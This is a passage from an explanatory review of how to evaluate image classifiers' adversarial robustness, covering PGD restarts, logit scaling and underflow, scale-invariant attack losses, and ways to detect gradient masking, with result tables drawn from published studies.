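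The test did not settle the original claim. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues added that the tested network had been trained to classify only clean images, with adversarial images used in the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training. Neither low-compute method had yet been tested against a stronger attack.

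### Separating steps from restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested all of these variants on three datasets, using 1,000 random test images from each. They trained most of the networks themselves because Kannan and colleagues had released none with clean pairing or squeezing. They first attacked each network with PGD's usual settings, then searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for a stronger attack, and finally repeated a stronger attack from many random starts. Their results therefore show the effect of tuning the settings first, then the effect of adding restarts.

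In the tables below, "full" adversarial training uses only perturbed images, and "half" uses equal numbers of clean and perturbed ones. Step sizes are in pixel levels out of 255. Attacks on the MNIST networks had an L∞ budget of 76.5 levels, or 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| MNIST network | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
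| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial pairing only | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half, with pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Full, with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Better attack step settings lowered the measured accuracy of logit squeezing by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The corresponding drops for full adversarial training were 2.5 and 4.7 points. An evaluator who tuned the steps but didn't add restarts would have reported 39.0% accuracy for logit squeezing, nearly eight times what remained after 10,000 runs.

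The split between restarts and step settings depends partly on the order of the tests. Mosbach and colleagues did not report 10,000 runs with the usual step settings, so restarts alone might also have found some of the errors they found by changing those settings. The final attack was also very large, at two million steps per image.

Changing the type of attack did not expose the problem by itself. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs. One run left accuracy at 54.1% for logit squeezing and 44.8% for clean logit pairing, both well above the results of one run of tuned PGD.

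On CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 16 levels, twice the usual one, which is why all the accuracies are low:

| CIFAR-10 network | 10 steps of 2, 1 run | 400 steps of 4, 1 run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial pairing only | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial training | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
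| Half, with pairing | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Full, with pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Most of the drop in accuracy here came from the step settings. Squeezing lost 20.0 points to them and 5.3 to restarts. It had the highest accuracy of the seven networks under the usual attack, but the second lowest with better step settings, even before restarts were added.

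The third dataset was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Each attack could again change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, and it targeted a random wrong class. One of the networks came from Kannan and colleagues, who had pretrained it on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned it with adversarial logit pairing.

| Tiny ImageNet network | 10 steps of 2, 1 run | 400 steps of 4, 1 run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
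|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial pairing only | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Released network, with pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial training | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half, with pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Full, with pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

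Better steps lowered the released network's robust accuracy by 21.8 points and restarts lowered it by 6.4, which moved the network from first place to below every adversarially trained network. Restarts also lowered the accuracy of those networks by 3.1 to 5.2 points, more than on CIFAR-10, so restarts can still matter after adversarial training.

Adversarial pairing still raised accuracy under attack, but by far less than the increase from 3.9% to 27.9% in the original paper. On CIFAR-10, adding it to half adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.8% to 70.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these gains reflected real robustness or a loss surface that even their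 strongest attack had trouble searching.

### When restarts change the ranking

Restarts can also change which of two networks looks more robust. On MNIST, full adversarial training had 93.8% accuracy with pairing and 92.7% without it after one run of the tuned attack. After 10,000 runs, accuracy had fallen by 8.1 points to 85.7% with pairing, and by 4.7 points to 88.0% without it.

Both leads are too small to show which network is more robust on MNIST as a whole. They amount to 11 and 23 of the 1,000 images, or 1.1 and 2.3 percentage points. If the two networks' results were independent, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 1.1 and 1.5 points. The reversal did not occur with half adversarial training, where pairing led by 95.3% to 93.1% after one run and by 89.9% to 88.2% after 10,000. Still, anyone who compared the two networks with full adversarial training after a single run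 would have concluded that pairing helped, and the result after 10,000 runs does not support that conclusion.

### Adversarially trained networks

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on downsampled ImageNet images and then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With 100 steps, the pre-trained network's accuracy fell only to 57.2%, which suggested that the attack was already near its full strength at 20 steps.

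Marius Mosbach tested the network independently with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and measured a lower accuracy of 52.9%. But he used a subset of 1,000 test images, so the 4.3-point difference may reflect the change of images as well as the restarts. If the subset was random, 52.9% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the same attack on the whole test set could plausibly give anything from 50% to 56%. Restarts would then have lowered accuracy by roughly 1 to 7 points. Running the attack once without restarts on the same 1,000 images would have narrowed this range considerably.

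Hendrycks and colleagues point out that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the 45.8% for the network without pretraining. The comparison puts their method at a disadvantage, because the 45.8% was measured with a weaker 20-step attack.

Tests on ImageNet avoid the problem of changing images, so they compare the effects of steps and starts more cleanly. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) attacked three networks with ε = 16/255 and random target classes. All three had been adversarially trained with 30 PGD steps. One was a standard ResNet-152, one had layers that remove noise from its internal features, and the third was their own design, which processes different parts of an image in 16 successive passes.

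| Network | 100 steps, 1 run | 100 steps, 100 runs | 1,000 steps, 1 run | 1,000 steps, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 39.77% | 39.15% | 37.41% | 35.75% |
| Feature denoising | 46.16% | 44.68% | 43.57% | 41.37% |
| Sequential attention | 47.76% | 47.09% | 46.74% | 45.78% |

Increasing the number of runs from one to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.62 to 2.20 percentage points. On every network, one run of 1,000 steps found more errors than 100 runs of 100 steps, with a tenth of the compute. Restarts also found more errors when each run was longer. Under this attack, 100 steps were evidently too few for many images.

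Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect than either. Zoran and colleagues replaced PGD's signed-gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. One run of 250 Adam steps reduced the three networks' accuracy to 26.38%, 32.99% and 36.83%, 8 to 9 percentage points below the results of 100 runs of 1,000 PGD steps. PGD with restarts had therefore missed many errors, even though extra runs were lowering accuracy only slowly.

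Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found a similar result with ten times as many restarts. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, they ran 50-step PGD with 1,000 restarts against a network trained with their own variant of adversarial training. Accuracy levelled off above the value AutoAttack gave.

### How much restarts add in 2026

The more recent *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to allocate queries among attacks. Each attack looks for the smallest perturbation that fools a network, so one run gives results for every ε. The algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever option brings the largest improvement per query, averaged over 17 robust networks. It can extend an attack's first run, restart that attack from up to five random points, or aim it at particular classes. No single run may use more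 than 1,000 queries.

For L∞ perturbations, the algorithm spent most of the larger budgets on restarts:

| Use of queries | 4,000 in total | 8,000 in total | 12,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First runs | 2,200 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Restarts | 1,800 | 5,600 | 8,700 |
| Targeted runs | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered accuracy very little. Scionis and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 images at the standard perturbation budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The extra queries lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks and left it unchanged on 13 of them. On the ten ImageNet networks, the largest drop was 0.6 points, or six images.

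These two findings are compatible because the algorithm only compares ways of using a query with one another, so restarts could be the best option available even when hardly any improvement was possible. Scionis and colleagues describe L∞ attacks as close to saturation even at low budgets, probably because researchers have concentrated on this norm in both training and evaluation.

The experiment measures the benefit of adding restarts when an evaluator already has several different attacks. It does not compare restarting with not restarting, since even the smallest budget included 1,800 queries' worth of restarts. It also does not cover hundreds or thousands of restarts of one attack, as in the tests by Mosbach and by Addepalli and colleagues.

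That return was larger under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all pixel changes. Restarts used 7,800 of the 8,000 queries separating the smallest and largest L1 budgets, so the difference in accuracy between those budgets is almost entirely due to restarts. The largest drop was 3.2 points, on an ImageNet network trained with L∞ perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, from 52.0% to 51.7%.

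### Why the effect varies so much

Restarts matter most when many images give each run a small but positive chance of success.

On an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, 390 of 1,000 images appeared robust after the first run of the tuned attack, but the other runs broke about 340 of them. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima in the loss surfaces of networks trained with logit squeezing or clean logit pairing, and a run could get stuck at any of them.

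Adversarial training tends to remove such images because it corrects errors that PGD finds from random starts. The errors that remain are either very hard to fix or hard for that attack to reach. On CIFAR-10, robust networks are also nearly linear, so later runs are likely to repeat the first. Gowal and colleagues found much less linearity in an MNIST network, which may help to explain why restarts lowered the result for full adversarial training by 4.7 points on MNIST and only 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the MNIST attack used 100 times as many runs.

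The L1 results also fit this explanation. Training against L∞ perturbations does not directly train the network to resist L1 attacks, so it may leave more errors that attacks find only from some starting points. Alternatively, L1 attacks may be harder to optimise.

Restarts may lower accuracy only slightly even when the loss surface is bumpy. The MNIST network trained with adversarial pairing alone had a local maximum at the clean image, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 runs of the attack. A plot shows the loss along only two of hundreds of directions, and bumps affect the measured accuracy only if there are misclassified inputs beyond them.

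The small drops in 2026 also partly reflect which networks Scionis and colleagues tested. They took most of them from a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, where a defence like logit squeezing would be unlikely to do well. Every attack in their pool needs useful gradients, so they warn that the pool does not faithfully test defences that hide gradients. A new defence with an unfamiliar loss surface could still show drops as large as those Mosbach and colleagues measured in 2018.

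## What can logits show about an attack that fails?

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack has no useful direction to follow, and the measured accuracy can be the same in both cases. Restarts help little if every start has the same defect. But the logits often differ, and an evaluator can record them during an attack with almost no extra computation.

### How large logits stop the gradient

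Let pᵢ be the softmax probability of class i, and y the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is

∂CE/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂CE/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other class i

An attack that climbs this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the pixels:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

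When the network is almost certain of the correct class, every term in the gradient is tiny. Under an L∞ budget, this alone does not weaken PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But if the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD leaves that pixel unchanged.

If the logits are (120, 10, 5, 0) and the first class is correct, the exact probabilities of the three wrong classes are about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁰ and 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³. Networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. All three probabilities therefore round to zero, p_y becomes exactly 1, and the gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0). PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes.

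Dividing all the logits by 10 gives (12, 1, 0.5, 0). The classes stay in the same order, so the decision doesn't change. But the gradient is now about (−3.3, 1.7, 1.0, 0.6) × 10⁻⁵, so PGD can move again.

The gradient fails in two stages. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, single precision rounds p_y to 1, so the attack stops pushing the correct logit down but still raises the others. The wrong-class probabilities round to 0 at a lead of between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats extremely small numbers. In half precision, a 16-bit format, they round to 0 by a lead of about 17.

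Even undefended networks can produce logits so far apart that the gradient vanishes. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. For one image, a network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the computed probability of the wrong class was zero, which left no usable gradient. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had one.

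For one ResNet-20 network, the first PGD step had a gradient of zero at every pixel on all 1,000 bubble images tested. An attack using the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 100% even when it could set every pixel to any value. With a loss that avoids the softmax, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero. At ε = 8/255, however, accuracy stayed at 100% with both losses. A zero gradient therefore means that the attack did not test the network, which may or may not be vulnerable at the budget used.

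### Two losses that avoid the softmax

For any number of classes, the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used in their 2016 attacks, is

CW = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

If B(x) contains an error, the margin loss is highest at an error, which cross-entropy does not guarantee. Its gradient with respect to the logits is −1 for the correct class and +1 for the highest-scoring other class, however large the logits are.

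Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss. Write z_π1, z_π2, z_π3 and so on for the logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes both by the same factor. The loss therefore stays the same in the worked example:

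| | Logits (120, 10, 5, 0) | Logits (12, 1, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−3.3, 1.7, 1.0, 0.6) × 10⁻⁵ |
| Margin loss | −110 | −11 |
| DLR loss | −110/115 ≈ −0.957 | −11/11.5 ≈ −0.957 |

The margin loss still depends on scale, so its values are not comparable between networks. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail. They compared the losses on 43 networks using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Across all their versions of PGD, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and at most 5 points better.

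DLR needs at least three classes. With only two, Mahmood and colleagues had to drop the denominator, which leaves the margin loss. When the correct class is far ahead, much of the DLR gradient can also go toward lowering the third logit, which does nothing to cause an error. In the worked example, differentiating the ratio gives a weight of 23 for raising the second logit, 22 for lowering the third, and 1 for lowering the correct one. This imbalance fades as the margin closes.

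A targeted version pushes towards a chosen class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator averages two logits because the original denominator would equal the numerator when t is the third-ranked class, leaving the loss stuck at −1. The averaged version needs at least four classes. Neither version helps if the logits jump erratically as the input changes, because the gradient is then uninformative under any loss.

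### When rescaling repairs the attack

The best-known case of vanishing gradients is a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

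On the full test set, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With targeted DLR it reduced accuracy to 41.16%, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had published 43.17%, so their own evaluation had largely avoided the problem.

Switching to targeted DLR changed more than the scale, since the attack also tried nine target classes in turn. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. Before each step, they divided the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, so that the top two always differed by 1. On the same network, this reduced accuracy under 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD from 79.12% to 40.15%. The margin loss left 40.07% and untargeted DLR 45.10%. Scale therefore explains nearly all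 of the original failure.

Yu and colleagues also tested the same rescaling on 14 other CIFAR-10 networks at the usual L∞ budget, and it lowered measured accuracy on all of them, by 0.45 to 3.18 points. They attribute this to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also changes the attack's direction. In the worked example, with exact arithmetic and the original logits, 99% of the upward push would go to the closest rival. That share falls to 51% when the logits are divided by 10, and to 35% when they are divided by the gap of 110. On networks with ordinary logits, the attack's gains may come from spreading the push more evenly across the rival classes.

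### Logits that are too small or too similar

Some networks need their logits scaled up instead. Geometry-aware reweighting is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images on which PGD succeeds in few steps, on the theory that they lie closest to the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with ε = 0.031. "Friendly" adversarial training is a related method that trains on milder adversarial examples.

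| Training method | 20 steps, 1 run | Same, logits × 10 | 40 steps, 5 runs | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

With unscaled logits, reweighting appears to add 7 points to the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under attack. When each network is attacked at the scale that lowers its accuracy most, reweighting is almost 3 points worse than ordinary adversarial training. A longer attack would not have revealed this, because 200 small PGD steps barely lowered the reweighted network's accuracy. In the table, multiplying the logits by 10 also made the attack much weaker on the other two networks, so an evaluator should try several scales and keep the worst result for each image.

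Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling the logits restores the gradient, and cite the rescaling test on the network of Atzmon and colleagues. But that test had to shrink the logits, and enlarging them can't fix underflow. A larger gradient also doesn't help an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. A more likely explanation is that small, similar logits make cross-entropy push towards all wrong classes at once. If the logits are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) and the first class is correct, the second class receives 41% of the upward push. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 94%.

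*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) compared the logits of 19 published CIFAR-10 networks and found both kinds of problem. A network by Mustafa and colleagues had very large logits. Networks by Jin and Rinard and by Pang and colleagues had logits close to zero with little spread. They gave no class a probability above 0.51, whereas the other networks assigned some classes a probability close to 1. A fourth network, by Ding and colleagues, had unusually high average confidence. The table gives these four networks' accuracy under Auto-PGD. "Jitter" is a loss designed by Schwinn and colleagues. It rescales the logits to a fixed range and adds random noise to vary the class that the attack targets.

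| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Jin and Rinard | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Pang and colleagues | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |

On the network of Jin and Rinard, rescaling alone cut accuracy under cross-entropy from about 52% to 18.29%, and most of the remaining drop came from the noise. Small logits can't fully explain the attacks' failure, because the margin loss also did badly and the signs of its gradient don't depend on the logits' scale. The gain from noise suggests that the attacks had kept targeting the wrong competing class on many images.

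Relying on a single comparison between attacks can be misleading. On the network of Ding and colleagues, cross-entropy and untargeted DLR give nearly the same robust accuracy, but Croce and Hein found that targeted DLR lowered it further, to 41.74%.

On all four networks with unusual logits, the usual cross-entropy PGD overestimated robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points compared with stronger attacks. The overestimate was considerably smaller on the other 15 networks. Unusual logits therefore seem to be a useful warning sign of an overestimate, but there were only four such networks, and Schwinn and colleagues identified them when stronger results were already available.

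### Margin histograms

A histogram of logit margins shows how close the images that withstood the attack came to being misclassified. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted margins on attacked CIFAR-10 training images in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training produced two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images with margins near zero. Geometry-aware reweighting and three related methods produced a single sharp peak near zero.

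These methods aim to protect the difficult images. The histograms suggest that the methods lowered the margins of easy images without raising those of difficult ones. Almost all the methods beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but their accuracy was lower under the strongest attack. One would expect this if many images had survived PGD by a small margin.

Kanai and colleagues used training images to see what each training method had done. An evaluation needs the same plot for test images, before and after the attack. If the two histograms are almost identical, the attack barely affected the logits. If the margins have moved and clustered just above zero, a slightly better attack may cause many of those images to be misclassified.

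### Does a large margin mean robustness?

A large margin protects an image only if the logits cannot change much within the perturbation budget. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most ε can change logit k by at most L_k · ε. The number L_k is called a Lipschitz constant. At worst, an attacker lowers the correct logit by L_y · ε and raises a rival by L_k · ε. Kanai and colleagues use this to show that the prediction is safe if, for every wrong class k,

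z_y − z_k > (L_y + L_k) · ε

Suppose that ε = 8/255 and an invented network has a margin of 110 on some image, with Lipschitz constants of 3,000 for every class. The margin would have to exceed a threshold of about 188 to guarantee the prediction, so it guarantees nothing. A second invented network has a margin of only 2, but its Lipschitz constants are 20, which lowers the threshold to about 1.26. No allowed perturbation can therefore change its prediction. Dividing the first network's logits by 10 reduces its margin to 11 and its threshold to 18.8, but leaves it exactly as vulnerable as before.

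An image that fails this test isn't necessarily vulnerable. The constants describe the steepest change anywhere, and the correct logit and its rival may not be able to move in opposite directions at once. Tight constants are also hard to compute for a deep network. An indicator that takes less computation is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute entries of its pixel gradient. If the network were linear near the image, this ratio would be the smallest L∞ change that causes an error. With a margin of 110 and a gradient sum of 5,000, it is 0.022, which is below 8/255 (about 0.031). Rescaling the logits does not affect the ratio, but it is only an estimate, and any error in the gradient makes it less accurate.

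*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends a network by multiplying its logits by a random factor before it returns its scores. The predicted class never changes, but black-box attackers who use the scores to choose their next step succeed much less often. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not work against attackers who use only the predicted class. The defence does not move the decision boundary, so it removes no adversarial examples.

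### How far apart should the losses be?

Cross-entropy and DLR give somewhat different results even on networks with no sign of trouble, so an evaluator needs to know how large a gap is normal. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) gives figures for recent adversarially trained networks. The networks below share one architecture, and each attack used 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

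| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy start, then DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.28% |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR partway through the attack beat using either loss alone, and the reverse order did worse. This fits the weights in the worked example, where DLR was least efficient while the correct class's logit was far above the others. Targeted DLR was stronger but took five to seven times as long.

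Cross-entropy did worst relative to DLR on the two datasets with many classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a possible reason unrelated to vanishing gradients. Cross-entropy can be higher on a correctly classified input than on a misclassified one, and the gap grows with the number of classes. For example, the loss is about 4.6 when probability is spread almost evenly over 100 classes with the correct class just ahead, but only about 0.7 when a wrong class narrowly beats the correct one and the two share nearly all the probability.

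Gaps of two to five points between cross-entropy and untargeted DLR are therefore unremarkable. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, report a gap of more than 75. Their masking method fine-tunes a network without adversarial training. On images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, it partly replaces the pixels for which the product of pixel value and loss gradient is largest. A second version adds a penalty on the variance of the logits, which resembles logit squeezing. They tested both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

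| Network | Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking and penalty | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking and penalty | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |

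Zhang and colleagues present masking as a test of their theory rather than a complete defence, and say its robustness depends on the attack's objective. Under the usual threat model, however, the attacker may choose any loss, so the masked ResNet-18's robust accuracy is at most 1.28%. The 77% figure measures only how poorly cross-entropy attacks work against it.

The penalty closes much of the gap between the losses, but the results still look unstable. On ResNet-18, replacing PGD with Auto-PGD while keeping the same loss cut accuracy by almost 26 points, compared with 0.2 points for the adversarially trained network. Logit squeezing also looked strong until Mosbach and colleagues used better step settings and many restarts, so the true robust accuracy may be well below 36.92%.

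### Which logit statistics to report

The first thing to check is the scale of the logits. The median and a high percentile of the logit margin on clean images, together with the number format, show whether underflow is possible. In single precision, underflow is impossible at a margin of 5 and likely at a margin of 100. The average confidence helps identify the opposite problem. If ten-class probabilities never rise much above one half, the cross-entropy gradient may be spread over too many classes.

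The share of gradient entries that are exactly zero is a direct test for underflow. Croce and Hein measured it only on correctly classified images, which is sensible because misclassified ones need no attack. The share is worth recording at several steps, since Mahmood and colleagues found that zero gradients could return after the first step. If it is high, the attack's failures are weak evidence of robustness. The attack may still be unreliable when the share is low, because small or similar logits can make cross-entropy a poor guide without making any gradient entry zero.

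Margin histograms before and after the attack show whether the attack moved the logits and how many images stayed correctly classified by only a small margin. Both histograms should use the same test images and the same axis, and the "after" value should be the lowest margin reached during the run. Comparisons between networks should use the margin divided by its gradient sum, since raw margins depend on the scale of the logits.

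The last item is accuracy under a scale-invariant loss, such as DLR, and under cross-entropy at several logit scales. If shrinking the logits makes the cross-entropy attack more effective and removes the zero gradients, the cause was numerical. If enlarging them lowers accuracy and there were few zero gradients originally, cross-entropy was probably pushing in a poor direction. If DLR finds errors that cross-entropy misses at every scale, the problem is another aspect of the cross-entropy objective. If all the losses give similar accuracy at every scale, the network may be robust, or its gradients may be a poor guide for all of these attacks.

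## How can gradient masking be told from robustness?

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks miss adversarial inputs within the perturbation budget. No test can rule it out completely, but an evaluator can catch many cases with a few simple comparisons. An evaluator can also check an attack by running it on a network with planted errors.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a way to overcome each.

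Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, as when very large logits cause underflow. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. The attacker can get around this by computing the network's output with the real encoding and the gradient as if the encoding were a similar smooth function. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its designers' attack and 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding had 47%.

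Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network. Each gradient describes only one random draw, and the next prediction uses another. Attackers can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images before classifying them. EOT reduced its accuracy to zero, whereas its designers' strongest attack had left 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible.

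Gradients vanish or explode in very deep computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies one factor per pass through the loop. After 200 passes, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 200 million times. An attacker can avoid this by writing the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searching over z without differentiating through the loop.

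### Masking that a network learns

A fully differentiable network can also learn to mask its gradients. In single-step adversarial training, the network has to classify FGSM examples correctly. It can do this by becoming robust, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. A sudden switch to the second solution during training is called catastrophic overfitting.

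In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks before and after such a collapse. The table gives accuracy at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 25-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255, no collapse | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255, collapse | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
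| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last network classified FGSM examples better than clean images. Along the gradient direction, the loss of such networks rose sharply near the image and then quickly fell again, so one long step overshot the peak. (The figures move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images, so gaps of a few points mean little.)

PGD exposes this kind of masking immediately, but other training methods can weaken PGD as well. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimises

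CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ ∈ B(x) of KL(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for x′ differ from those for x. β sets the weight of this penalty, which resembles adversarial logit pairing.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 repeatedly and changed only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these accuracies at ε = 8/255:

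| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| 10-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB, which seeks the smallest successful change | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack, worst case per input | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A researcher who chose between these runs by clean accuracy or 10-step PGD would pick the masked one, although it is only about half as robust.

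Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs met this criterion at a learning rate of 0.1.

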